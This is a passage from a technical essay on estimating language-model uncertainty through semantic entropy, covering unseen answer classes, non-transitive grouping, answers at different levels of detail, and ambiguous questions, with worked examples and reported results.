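Missing a rare answer may do little harm in error detection, but it matters more when estimating a credence. For example, ten samples will usually give an estimate of zero for the probability that the model assigns to a rare but dangerous diagnosis.

Missing classes also bias the entropy estimate. If a model spreads its answers evenly over 20 meanings, the true semantic entropy is 4.32 bits, but an estimate from the raw counts of ten draws can't exceed 3.32 bits. Entropy computed from raw counts is too low on average.

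*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) brings in a correction from statistics, where ecologists face the same problem when they count species. It starts with the Good-Turing estimate of coverage, the total probability of the classes that have turned up:

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of draws and $f_1$ the number of classes drawn exactly once. To see why this works, set aside one draw and ask whether its class appears among the others. The answer is no exactly when the class was drawn once. So $f_1/n$ is the share of draws that would have been a surprise given the rest, and it estimates the chance that the next draw will be one too.

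Suppose ten draws on a harder question fall into four classes of 6, 2, 1 and 1. Two classes appeared only once, so the estimated coverage is 0.8, which leaves a probability of 0.2 for meanings that haven't appeared. Dividing the four observed classes by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of five classes in all.

An estimator that Chao and Shen published in 2003 uses the coverage to correct the entropy. With $\hat{p}_i$ the share of draws in group $i$,

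$$\hat{H} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_i \log_2(\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat{C}\hat{p}_i)^n}.$$

The numerator scales down every class's share to leave some probability for classes the sample missed. The denominator is the estimated chance that a class of this size appears at least once in $n$ draws. For a class drawn once, that chance is 0.57, so its term is multiplied by about 1.75 to account for classes of similar size that were never drawn. The correction raises the entropy estimate from 1.57 bits to 2.05.

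This corrects the entropy but doesn't improve the class probabilities. It scales the leading answer's share down from 0.60 to 0.48, although the raw share of a given class was already right on average. It also can't identify which meanings are missing.

The coverage estimate is also crude with so few draws. It is 1 if all ten answers agree, even though ten draws would miss an answer with a probability of 0.05 about 60% of the time. If all ten differ, the estimate is 0 and the formula breaks down. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) therefore combines Good-Turing with a second estimate of the number of classes, based on how similar the sampled answers are, and reports the largest gains at the smallest sample sizes. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) uses the group counts to fit a distribution that allows for unseen classes.

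None of these methods can recover an answer that the sampling settings exclude. At each step, Farquhar and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 0.9, up to a maximum of 50 tokens. Suppose a reply to a yes/no question starts with the token "Yes" with probability 0.92 and with "No" with probability 0.08. The cutoff removes "No", so no sampled reply would start with it, however many one drew.

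### Why the groups can depend on the order

Adding up probabilities by meaning requires a partition, in which every answer belongs to exactly one class. Real mutual entailment provides one because it is transitive. If A and B entail each other, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. A model's judgments of entailment needn't be transitive, because the model classifies each pair separately. It can accept A and B as equivalent, and B and C as equivalent, but reject A and C because the small differences add up.

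Suppose a model is asked how long the River Murray is. Out of ten draws, four say "About 2,400 km", two say "About 2,500 km" and four say "About 2,600 km". The judge treats answers 100 km apart as the same, but not answers 200 km apart. Since each new answer is compared only with the first member of a group, the result depends on which answer came first:

| First answer drawn | Groups | Shares | Entropy |
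| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400 km | {2,400, 2,500} and {2,600} | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.97 bits |
| 2,500 km | {2,400, 2,500, 2,600} | 1.0 | 0 bits |
| 2,600 km | {2,600, 2,500} and {2,400} | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.97 bits |

The group containing "About 2,400 km" has a share of 0.6, 1.0 or 0.4 depending on the order in which the answers are drawn, although the answers and the judge are the same each time. This share can't be the model's credence, because the credence doesn't depend on the order of the draws.

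Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups may depend on the order in which they compare answers, but report that this caused no noticeable problem because the matches they inspected usually looked clear-cut. That is plausible for trivia, where most answers are names, but less reassuring for quantities, descriptions and explanations, which can differ by degrees.

One way to remove the dependence on order is to link every two answers that the judge accepts as the same, then treat all answers connected by a chain of links as one group. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) does this because its judge, a prompted language model, may not give transitive judgments. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, merges chains of mutual entailment in the same way. For the River Murray, this always gives one group with a share of 1. However, a long chain can join very different answers.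 If the model's answers ran from 2,400 km to 3,000 km in steps of 100 km, they would all end up in one group, and the group's total probability would not be the probability of any particular length. *HEDGE* adds a filter for contradictions to keep opposite answers in separate groups.

Requiring every pair within a group to match would prevent such chains, but it wouldn't settle whether "About 2,500 km" belongs with the shorter or the longer estimate. The judge's verdicts don't determine a unique partition in this case, so any rule that produces one has to rely on something besides those verdicts.

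### How good the comparisons are

Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa's judgments against 300 hand-labelled examples each from TriviaQA and CoQA. DeBERTa was right on 92.7% of the TriviaQA examples and about 95% of the CoQA examples. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical and DeBERTa's accuracy in a sample of 100 fell to 61%.

Hoche and colleagues give a much bleaker picture. They separate every method of this kind into two parts, a comparison that says how similar two answers are and a rule that turns all the comparisons into one score. They argue that researchers have concentrated on the rule while borrowing the comparison from models built for other purposes. To show the consequences, they tested the usual comparisons on sets of 1,000 pairs:

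| Comparison | Pairs tested | Should be | Mean similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment model | correct answers of very different lengths | high | 0.29 |
| Entailment model | a correct sentence and the bare name | high | 0.27 |
| Sentence encoder | a correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | low | 0.91 |
| Answering model's internal state | contradictory answers with the same ending | low | 0.87 |

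A sentence encoder turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" share their subject and most of their words, which explains the high similarity. But the figures for entailment models and encoders aren't on the same scale. An encoder that gave 0.91 to contradictory answers and 0.99 to equivalent ones could still separate them with a threshold between those values.

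The low figures for entailment models are more worrying for class probabilities. If the judge separates short answers from long ones, the nine Canberra draws split into five short and four long. Canberra's share then drops from 0.9 to 0.5, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 1.36 bits. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) describes how splitting paraphrases makes the model look too uncertain and merging different meanings makes it look too certain.

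These diagnostics don't directly contradict the 92.7% accuracy reported by Kuhn and colleagues. OPT's trivia answers followed a prompt full of short examples, so most were probably of similar length. The accuracy figure also includes pairs that are easy to tell apart, while Hoche and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that differ in form. They also tested models trained specifically for entailment, whereas the main *Nature* experiments used GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with those of people.

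Hoche and colleagues then trained a comparison for the purpose. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B and had another model mark each one as correct or incorrect. From these they formed triplets of a correct answer $a$, another correct answer $p$ and an incorrect answer $n$ to the same question. An encoder reads the question together with each answer and returns a vector of length 1, and training minimizes

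$$\max\bigl(0,\; \langle \phi_a, \phi_n\rangle - \langle \phi_a, \phi_p\rangle + 0.2\bigr),$$

where $\langle \phi_a, \phi_n\rangle$ is the similarity of the two vectors. The loss reaches zero once the two correct answers are more similar than the correct and the incorrect one by at least 0.2. Since the incorrect answer is about the same question and often has the same structure, the encoder has to attend to the fact that differs. Using incorrect answers to other questions instead gave a clearly worse result.

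They put the new comparison into existing methods and tested them on six other models, three for text and three for questions about images, with three collections each. The results are mean AUROCs over the 18 combinations:

| Method | Usual comparison | Trained comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy, string probabilities | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Semantic entropy, counts | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel language entropy, better of two versions | 0.682 | 0.756 |
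| Entropy of encoder similarities | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The best result rose from 0.68 to 0.76, and 120 of 126 individual comparisons improved, including those for a method that uses token probabilities alone. This strongly supports the claim that the judgment of sameness had been limiting these methods. The size of the gain is less certain, because semantic entropy started from an unusually low level. With the usual comparison, it scored 0.577 on TriviaQA, against 0.83 in Kuhn and colleagues' experiment, and did slightly worse than chance on another collection, WebQuestions. The models and prompts differ, but using a capable language model to judge sameness might have closed part of the gap without any training.

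The encoder is trained on labels for whether answers are correct and tested on whether it helps predict correctness, so it might have learned something about truth as well as sameness of meaning. Hoche and colleagues reply that it never receives the labels as input. They show that it gives a similarity of 0.980 to two sentences that name Madrid as the capital of France, and 0.975 to two that name Paris, but one example of each kind is weak evidence. Training also never compares two incorrect answers with each other, so nothing directly teaches the encoder to separate "Madrid" from "Rome". This may not matter much for detecting errors, but the class probabilities of wrong answers depend on that separation.

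Even a good encoder doesn't guarantee a partition. For semantic entropy, Hoche and colleagues count two answers as the same when their similarity exceeds 0.5. If three answers have vectors of length 1 at angles of 0, 50 and 100 degrees, neighbouring vectors have a similarity of 0.64 and the outer two have −0.17. The middle answer then matches both of the others, but the outer two don't match each other, as with the three lengths of the River Murray.

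### Graded similarity and the loss of class probabilities

If sameness comes in degrees, one can give up on groups and compute an entropy from the similarities themselves. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) does this with a kernel, a square table that holds a similarity for every pair of sampled answers and meets certain mathematical conditions. After rescaling so that the diagonal sums to 1, the kernel $K$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ that are never negative and also sum to 1. The method takes their entropy, known in physics as the von Neumann entropy:

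$$H(K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i.$$

If two answers have similarity $s$ and the similarities are used directly as the kernel, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Two unrelated answers ($s = 0$) give an entropy of 1 bit, and two equivalent ones ($s = 1$) give 0 bits. At $s = 0.5$, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. Semantic entropy would be either 0 or 1 bit, depending on whether the two answers were counted as equivalent.

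In the kernels that Hoche and colleagues tested, the answers are points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers. Something like heat spreads along the links for a set time, and the kernel entry for two answers is the amount that gets from one to the other. Two answers can therefore count as related through intermediate answers without being merged.

When every similarity is 0 or 1 and the answers fall into separate groups, using the similarities directly as the kernel makes the nonzero eigenvalues equal to the groups' shares. For the ten Canberra draws, these eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.47 bits, as before. In this sense, graded entropy includes semantic entropy as a special case.

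When the answers don't fall into clean groups, the eigenvalues don't belong to particular meanings. Suppose the River Murray answers have a similarity of 0.7 when they are 100 km apart and 0.3 when they are 200 km apart. The eigenvalues for the ten draws are then 0.68, 0.28 and 0.04, whatever the order of the draws, and the entropy is 1.07 bits. The eigenvalue 0.68 belongs to a mixture of all three lengths, so it isn't the probability of any one of them.

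One could instead score each length by its average similarity to the ten draws. This gives 0.66 for 2,400 km, 0.76 for 2,500 km and 0.66 for 2,600 km. The scores add up to 2.08, so they can't be probabilities of mutually exclusive answers, and rescaling them would make "About 2,500 km" the most probable answer even though the model gave it least often. Graded methods can measure how scattered the answers are, and in Hoche and colleagues' tests they detected errors better than semantic entropy did, but they don't give a probability that the river is about 2,500 km long.

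## Answers at different levels of detail

Two answers can be neither equivalent nor rivals, because one of them entails the other. Suppose a model answers the question of when a certain woman was born as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| "1961" | 0.60 |
| "August 1961" | 0.10 |
| "The 1960s" | 0.05 |
| "1962" | 0.25 |

"August 1961" entails "1961", but not vice versa. A procedure that groups answers only if they entail each other therefore puts each of the four answers in its own class, and "The 1960s" gets a class probability of 0.05. Yet all four answers entail that she was born in the 1960s, so a coherent credence in that proposition based on these numbers has to be 1. The entropy is also too high. It is 1.49 bits over the four classes, but only 0.83 bits if one leaves out "The 1960s" and counts just the disagreement between 1961 and 1962.

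Merging two answers whenever one entails the other doesn't help, because "1961" and "1962" would both join "The 1960s" and end up in the same class. Hoche and colleagues have a related problem, because they assume that all correct answers to a question form a single class. Some graders accept answers that are more specific or less specific than the reference answer, as the grading prompt in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) does. If 1961 is the right year, such a grader marks "The 1960s" as correct, and training on its labels pulls that answer towards "1961" and away from "1962", although both years entail it.

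### Lower and upper bounds

One can drop the partition and add up probabilities separately for each proposition $A$. The answers that entail $A$ give a lower bound, and the answers compatible with $A$ give an upper bound:

$$\underline{P}(A) = \sum_{c \text{ entails } A} P(c \mid x), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \sum_{c \text{ compatible with } A} P(c \mid x).$$

| She was born... | Lower bound | Upper bound |
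| --- | --- | --- |
| in August 1961 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| in 1961 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| in 1962 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| in 1963 | 0 | 0.05 |
| in the 1960s | 1 | 1 |
| in some year other than 1961 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

For 1961, the bounds differ by the 0.05 of "The 1960s", which leaves the year open.

The bounds respect entailment. Any answer that entails "August 1961" also entails "1961", so neither bound can drop when a claim gets less specific. They also handle negation correctly, since the lower bound for "1961" and the upper bound for "not 1961" add up to 1. But neither bound is a credence by itself. The lower bounds for the decade's ten years sum to 0.95, while the decade has a lower bound of 1. To get a coherent credence, one has to divide the remaining 0.05 among the years, and the bounds are the lowest and highest values that any division can give.

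The result depends on a good judge of one-way entailment. If the judge wrongly accepted that "1961" entails "August 1961", the lower bound for "August 1961" would rise from 0.10 to 0.70.

### Belief and plausibility

The two sums have the form of belief and plausibility in Dempster-Shafer theory. *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer in Evidential Reasoning* (2013) traces the theory to work by Arthur Dempster in 1967 and Glenn Shafer in 1976. Ordinary probability divides a total of 1 among single possibilities. Dempster-Shafer theory also allows some of it, called mass, to go to a set of possibilities without saying how the members share it. With $m(B)$ the mass on the set $B$,

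$$\text{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \text{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \varnothing} m(B).$$

Here the possibilities are dates of birth. The answer "1961" stands for the set of all 365 days in that year, and the mass on this set is 0.60.

According to *Using Belief Functions for Uncertainty Management and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), the theory assumes that the possibilities are mutually exclusive and cover every case, that the masses sum to 1, and that the empty set has no mass. Dates of birth meet these conditions. The theory also takes the mass on a set to represent evidence for exactly that set. In an example from *The dynamics of belief* (2022), a car is known only to have a single colour. The belief that it is blue or not blue is 1, but the belief in each alternative is 0 because there is no evidence for either.

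Dempster's rule, which combines two mass functions, requires distinct bodies of evidence. The rule intersects every set from one source with every set from the other, multiplies their masses, discards the contradictory pairs and rescales the remaining masses. Combining the birth-year answers with a copy of themselves raises the belief in 1961 from 0.70 to 0.86, although the copy contains no new information. Two batches of samples from the same model are not distinct evidence, so one should pool them instead of applying the rule.

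Several groups have applied the theory to language models. The application closest to sampled answers is *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification* (2025), which asks a model the same question repeatedly and builds a mass function from the responses that support a claim, refute it or are neutral. Levels of detail don't come up because the responses are verdicts on a fixed claim. Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Random-Set Large Language Models*, instead train a model to predict beliefs over sets of tokens. Their example is the sentence "Joe likes to play", with "baseball" and "basketball" as possible next words. A mass of 0.5 on each word means something different from a mass of 1 on the pair, but an ordinary model would give each word a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

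Mubashar and colleagues turn beliefs back into probabilities by dividing each set's mass equally among its members, which gives the pignistic probability. For the birth year, each year of the decade gets a tenth of 0.05, so 1961 has a probability of 0.705. Dividing the 0.05 equally between the two years that the model mentioned would give 0.725 instead, and the model's answers provide no reason to prefer either division.

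Bounds can also come from disagreement between models. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, train several small add-ons to one model and use the lowest and highest probabilities that the resulting versions give each answer as its bounds. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower bound exceeds the upper bound of every alternative. On multiple-choice questions, it committed 73% to 91% of the time and was right in 89% to 98% of those cases. For free-form answers, the method raises the upper bounds by the probability of answers that were never written out.

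Their rule would choose 1961 over 1962 in the table above, since 0.70 is greater than 0.30. But if "The 1960s" were also a candidate, its lower bound of 1 would be higher than both. The candidates must be mutually exclusive, or the rule will favour the vaguest one.

### When detail doesn't follow confidence

The bounds count "The 1960s" as leaving the year open and "1961" as a commitment to that year. But the level of detail in an answer may depend on something other than the model's information about the year. If someone asks "In which decade was she born?", the model may answer "The 1960s" every time. The bounds for 1961 would then be 0 and 1, even though the model has as much information about the year as before.

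Answers with too much detail can put the credence outside the bounds, which doesn't happen with too little detail. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday but fills in "1 January" half the time because many databases use that date as a placeholder. The lower bound for 1 January is then 0.5, far above any credence the model's information could justify.

In practice, models seem to give too much detail. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The year was right, but all three dates were wrong. One possible cause is that people reward detail. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) notes that raters of conversational systems, and some raters of factual answers, are instructed to prefer specific responses.

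Yona and colleagues built a test called GRANOLA QA to measure the effect. They took 12,452 questions about people, places and works, looked up descriptions of the entities in the database Wikidata, and had Google's PaLM 2-L write vaguer versions of each right answer. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the accepted answers are, from most to least specific, Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. In a manual check of 124 questions, all the answers were correct, though 6% of the questions included a trivial answer and 9% had a level in the wrong place.

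An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level, where level 1 is the most specific. An answer that matches level $i$ has informativeness $e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$, and one that matches no level has informativeness 0. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how quickly informativeness falls as answers get vaguer.

When PaLM 2-L gave its most probable answer, 49.5% of its answers were right at the most specific level, 5.6% were right only at a vaguer level, and 44.9% were not right at any level. If the model had adjusted its level of detail to its confidence, one would expect far more answers to be right only at a vaguer level.

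### Retreating to a vaguer answer

Yona and colleagues also tested a way to make answers vaguer when the model is unsure. Their method, DRAG, samples several answers and asks a language model to state what they have in common, or to say "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. The three dates for Mark Bils should become "1958".

For PaLM 2-M, a smaller version of the model, the most probable answer was wrong 50% of the time. DRAG and the alternatives, which let the model decline to answer, all reduced this to between 35% and 37%. DRAG declined only 7% of the questions, compared with 20% for an alternative, and gave correct but vaguer answers 20% of the time instead of 5%. When vaguer answers counted, its accuracy also held up for little-known people and places, while accuracy at the most specific level fell steeply. Yona and colleagues take this to mean that models have learned less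 detailed facts about rare entities. But some of the accuracy may come from guessing. As they note, a model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name without having learned anything about the person.

DRAG looks for the most specific claim that every sampled answer entails, so the claim's lower bound in the sample is 1. For the woman's birth year, that claim is "the 1960s". A single answer of "1935" would broaden it to "the 20th century".

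A less strict rule returns the most specific claim whose lower bound reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.6 gives "1961" and a threshold of 0.9 gives "the 1960s". *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* applies this idea to long texts by replacing uncertain details with vaguer statements, and its method works with any confidence score. A higher threshold removes more detail and makes the text more reliable.

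To meet a target such as 90% correct answers, one can set the threshold using questions with known answers. Conformal prediction does this, and Manchingal and colleagues list it among the existing ways to trade detail for accuracy. In a simple version, one takes 99 questions and finds, for each, the lowest threshold at and above which the returned answer is always correct. (Saying nothing counts as correct, so every question has such a threshold.) The 90th smallest of these 99 thresholds is high enough for a new question of the same kind at least 90% of the time.

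This works even if the lower bounds are badly inflated, because inflated bounds lead to a higher threshold. But the guarantee is an average over questions, so it doesn't mean the model should have a credence of 0.9 in each answer it returns.

### Scores that use one-way entailment

Some newer uncertainty scores use one-way entailment without computing bounds. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, propose a score called Logical Graph Uncertainty. It starts with the usual meaning classes and works as follows:

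1. Draw an arrow from each class to every class it entails.
2. Keep the most specific classes, which are those that no arrow points to.
3. Give each of these its own probability plus that of every class it entails.
4. Rescale the results to sum to 1 and compute their entropy.
5. Multiply the entropy by 1 plus the share of pairs among the most specific classes that contradict each other.

In the birth-year example, the most specific answers are "August 1961" and "1962". The first gets 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.75 and the second gets 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, which are the upper bounds from the table. They add up to 1.05 because both include the 0.05 for "The 1960s", and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.71 and 0.29. The entropy is 0.86 bits, which doubles to 1.73 because the two answers contradict each other.

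Dong and colleagues tested the score on four question collections and eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It had the best average rank among the scores compared. Its largest gain over semantic entropy was 7.1% in AUROC, on questions whose answers differed in their level of detail or were otherwise logically related. On a second measure, which tracks accuracy as the system declines more of the questions with the most uncertain answers, the largest gain was 3.5%. The entailment model's judgments were transitive in 97.0% of the cases checked, and its judgments of contradiction were symmetric in 92.8%. The judgments were therefore mostly consistent with one another, though they could still be wrong.

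The score may detect errors well, but the rescaled numbers can't serve as credences. "August 1961" gets 0.71 mainly because of answers that don't mention a month. Suppose 0.01 of its probability went to "May 1961" instead. "May 1961" would also get 0.65 from the vaguer answers, and the rescaled numbers would become 0.44 for August, 0.39 for May and 0.18 for 1962. This small shift between two months would cut the figure for 1962 by more than a third, even though the bounds for 1961 and 1962 wouldn't change.

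*SeSE* (2025) also connects the sampled answers with directed links, which can vary in strength. It arranges the answers into a hierarchy and computes an entropy from that hierarchy. The result is again one score for the whole set of answers instead of a probability for each claim.

### Answers that make several claims

A long answer, such as a biography, entails many propositions. If one biography contains the sentence "She was born in 1961 and studied painting", another may agree with one of these claims and contradict the other. Treating every combination of claims as a separate class would put almost every biography in its own class, however much it agreed with the others.

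The bounds still work if applied to one claim at a time. Suppose that out of ten biographies, six give her birth year as 1961, one gives 1962 and three don't mention it. The lower bound for 1961 is 0.6 and the upper bound is 0.9. The lower bound is 0.4 below 1, and 0.3 of that gap comes from biographies that omit the year, which may not indicate how confident the model is.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about each claim directly. They split a long text into single claims and, for each claim, have a language model write questions that the claim could answer. The original model answers each question several times, and they compute the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. A claim's score is the average semantic entropy over its questions.

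Leaving out a detail no longer counts as doubt about it, but the result depends on which questions are asked. "When was she born?" tests the year, while "In which month of 1961 was she born?" presupposes it. Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer is most common, so it doesn't show whether the new answers support the claim. If the text gives 1961 and the model answers the first question three more times, the entropy over all four answers is 0.81 bits whether two of the new answers are 1961 and one is 1962, or all three are 1962. The share of new answers that agree with the text would distinguish the two cases.

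### Separating the claim from the choice of what to say

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, try to isolate the uncertainty that bears on whether a claim is true, without sampling new answers. They distinguish three sources of uncertainty about a model's next word: what kind of claim to make, how to word it, and which piece of information to give. Only the last suggests that the claim may be wrong.

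Suppose a model has written "She graduated in" and gives the next word these invented probabilities: "1985" 0.50, "art" 0.20, "economics" 0.20 and "painting" 0.10. The model writes "art", which has a probability of only 0.20 largely because the model could have given a year instead of a subject.

The method, claim-conditioned probability, puts each alternative word into the claim and has an entailment model compare the result with the original. Alternatives that entail the original count as having the same meaning. Alternatives that contradict it count as rival claims of the same kind. The method drops neutral alternatives, which it treats as different kinds of claims. For a word $w$,

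$$\text{CCP}(w) = \frac{\text{probability of the words that entail the original}}{\text{probability of the words that entail or contradict it}}.$$

If the judge treats a degree in painting as a degree in art, the numerator for "art" is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Adding the probability of "economics" gives a denominator of 0.50, so the value of "art" is 0.60. To score a whole claim, the method multiplies the values of its words, counting words such as "the" and "in" as 1.

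The numerator is a lower bound of the kind above, because an alternative has to entail the original but need not be entailed by it. Applied to whole answers about the birth year, the formula gives 0.70/(0.70 + 0.25) = 0.74 for "1961", which lies between the bounds of 0.70 and 0.75. It correctly gives 1 for "The 1960s". Dropping the neutral answers amounts to assuming that they would have split between the claim and its rivals in the same proportion as the other answers.

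Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies of well-known people, written by seven models in four languages. For the English biographies, FactScore, an automatic fact-checker, checked each claim against Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROC of three scores for separating supported from unsupported claims.

| Model | Claim-conditioned probability | Product of word probabilities | P(True) |
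| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The improvement is consistent, but the scores are still far from reliable. Errors by the fact-checker are probably part of the reason, since it agreed with human labels only 77.2% of the time. On 100 Vicuna claims that people had labelled, the method reached 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the product of word probabilities and 0.72 for FactScore. With so few claims, its lead over FactScore could be due to chance. Fadeeva and colleagues didn't test whether the values were calibrated.

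Each value also depends on what the model has already written. If a biography wrongly gives her year of birth as 1962 and then gives her age at graduation as 23, the model may assign a very high probability to "1985" as the year of graduation. The claim-conditioned probability of that year will be high as well, although both probabilities would have been much lower if the biography had given the right year of birth.

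## One answer string, several propositions

Grouping by meaning brings together answers that express the same proposition in different words. The opposite problem is that identical answers can express different propositions. For example, two American football players are named Clay Matthews. If a model replies "91.5" to the question "How many sacks (a type of tackle) does Clay Matthews have in his career?", the reply is true of Clay Matthews III but false of Clay Matthews Jr., who had 69.5. The string "91.5" doesn't show which player it is about.

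Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, give this question as an example of a shared name. Questions can leave other things open too:

- The sense of a word. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, quote the question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The answer is dyslexia if "mix up" means confuse, and an anagram if it means rearrange.
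- The time and place of asking. "Who is the president of this country?", an example from Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, has different answers in different countries and years. So a reply that begins "The president is..." makes a different claim in each.
- An unstated standard. The tallest building in the world could be the one with the highest tip or the one with the highest occupied floor, as Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, point out.
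- The event that the asker has in mind. In the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, Meredith and Derek marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7, so the question of when they get married has two readings.

### What a sentence means and what it says

The philosopher David Kaplan gave an influential account of indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now", in *Demonstratives* (1989). An indexical has a fixed meaning, which Kaplan calls its character, and this is a rule that determines what the word refers to in each context. The rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is speaking. A sentence also has a character, which determines the proposition it expresses in each context. Kaplan calls that proposition the sentence's content.

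*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) includes the question "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" The reply "We rank first" has the same character wherever someone says it. In Tokyo, it expresses the proposition that Tokyo ranks first, which is true according to the dataset. In Shanghai, which ranks third, it expresses the false proposition that Shanghai ranks first. Someone can coherently have a credence of 1 in the first proposition and 0 in the second.

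Ambiguous words work differently. For example, "mix up" has two fixed meanings, and context determines only which one the speaker means. In both cases, a string expresses a proposition only under a particular reading, so assigning a credence requires specifying the reading as well as the string.

### The mixture over readings

Suppose a question $x$ has several readings $r$, and each answer $a$ is given under one of them. By the rules of probability,

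$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

Say a model takes "Clay Matthews" to mean Clay Matthews III with probability 0.6 and Clay Matthews Jr. with probability 0.4, and is certain of both players' totals:

| Reading | Probability of the reading | "91.5" | "69.5" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clay Matthews III | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Clay Matthews Jr. | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Class probability | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

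The semantic entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum for two answers, although the model is certain of each player's record. The two answers address different questions, even though they look like rivals, so their credences can add up to more than 1. A model that is certain of both totals should have a credence of 1 in each claim.

The reverse error occurs when two readings share an answer. Suppose a model is equally likely to interpret "tallest building" as measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, and answers "Burj Khalifa" with probability 0.95 on the first reading and 0.65 on the second. The class probability of "Burj Khalifa" is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80. Even if 0.95 and 0.65 are the model's credences in the two propositions, 0.80 is not its credence in either. Conditional probabilities of 1.00 and 0.60 would give the same sum, so one can't recover the credences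 from the sum.

The formula also assumes that the model gives every answer under some reading of the question. A model can write "Burj Khalifa" without applying any particular standard, so the probabilities of the readings may not correspond to anything definite in the model. One way to define them is to have the model name its reading in each reply. If 60 out of 100 replies name Clay Matthews III and 54 of those give 91.5, the probability of 91.5 given that reading is 54/60 = 0.90.

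Even then, the reading a model chooses can depend on what it knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows only the later film may answer "Scarlett Johansson" almost every time. The answer's class probability is then close to 1, but only because the model has no information about the other reading.

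### What a grouping step can see

Whether two answers mean the same thing depends on the question. The first Harry Potter film premiered on 4 November 2001 and opened in British and American cinemas on 16 November. These dates are different answers to "When did the film come out?" but give the same answer to "In which year did the film come out?" A judge that compares the dates without seeing the question will get one of these cases wrong. Hoche and colleagues criticize general-purpose sentence encoders partly for not using the question directly.

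Giving the judge the question solves only part of the problem. If the question is about the tallest building, one answer of "Burj Khalifa" may be about the tip and another about the highest floor. The judge's input doesn't include that difference, so the judge will always put the two answers in the same group, even if it makes no errors in comparing meanings. The input also lacks the date and place of the conversation unless the prompt includes them.

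Replies that state which reading of the question they answer give the judge more information. "In the 1967 film, it was Sterling Holloway" and "In the 2016 film, it was Scarlett Johansson" are both true. But neither entails the other, so semantic entropy still puts them in separate groups and counts the difference as uncertainty.

### How common such questions are

Min and colleagues took 14,042 questions from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches that earlier work had treated as having one answer each. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and, when they found several, wrote a separate version of the question for each. In the development and test sets, two people annotated each question and a third checked their work. They found more than one answer for 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions.

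In a sample of 100 questions, 39% left open which event the asker meant, 23% which person or thing, and 13% which time. Some questions were in several categories. The overall rate of ambiguity depends on how finely one distinguishes readings, and many of the ambiguities only became apparent after reading Wikipedia. For example, few people who ask when a film came out are wondering whether to count the premiere. The dataset treats all the answers to a question as equally plausible, so it provides no estimates of $P(r \mid x)$.

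Zhang and Choi estimated that the answers to about 16.5% of NQ-Open questions depend on time or place. They collected answers for different dates and locations and used them to test the question-answering systems of the time. Even with an updated copy of Wikipedia, systems that look up passages in it were about 15 percentage points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed since the training data was collected than on those whose answers hadn't. Accuracy was also 10 points lower for rare locations than for common ones.

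### Separating ambiguity from doubt

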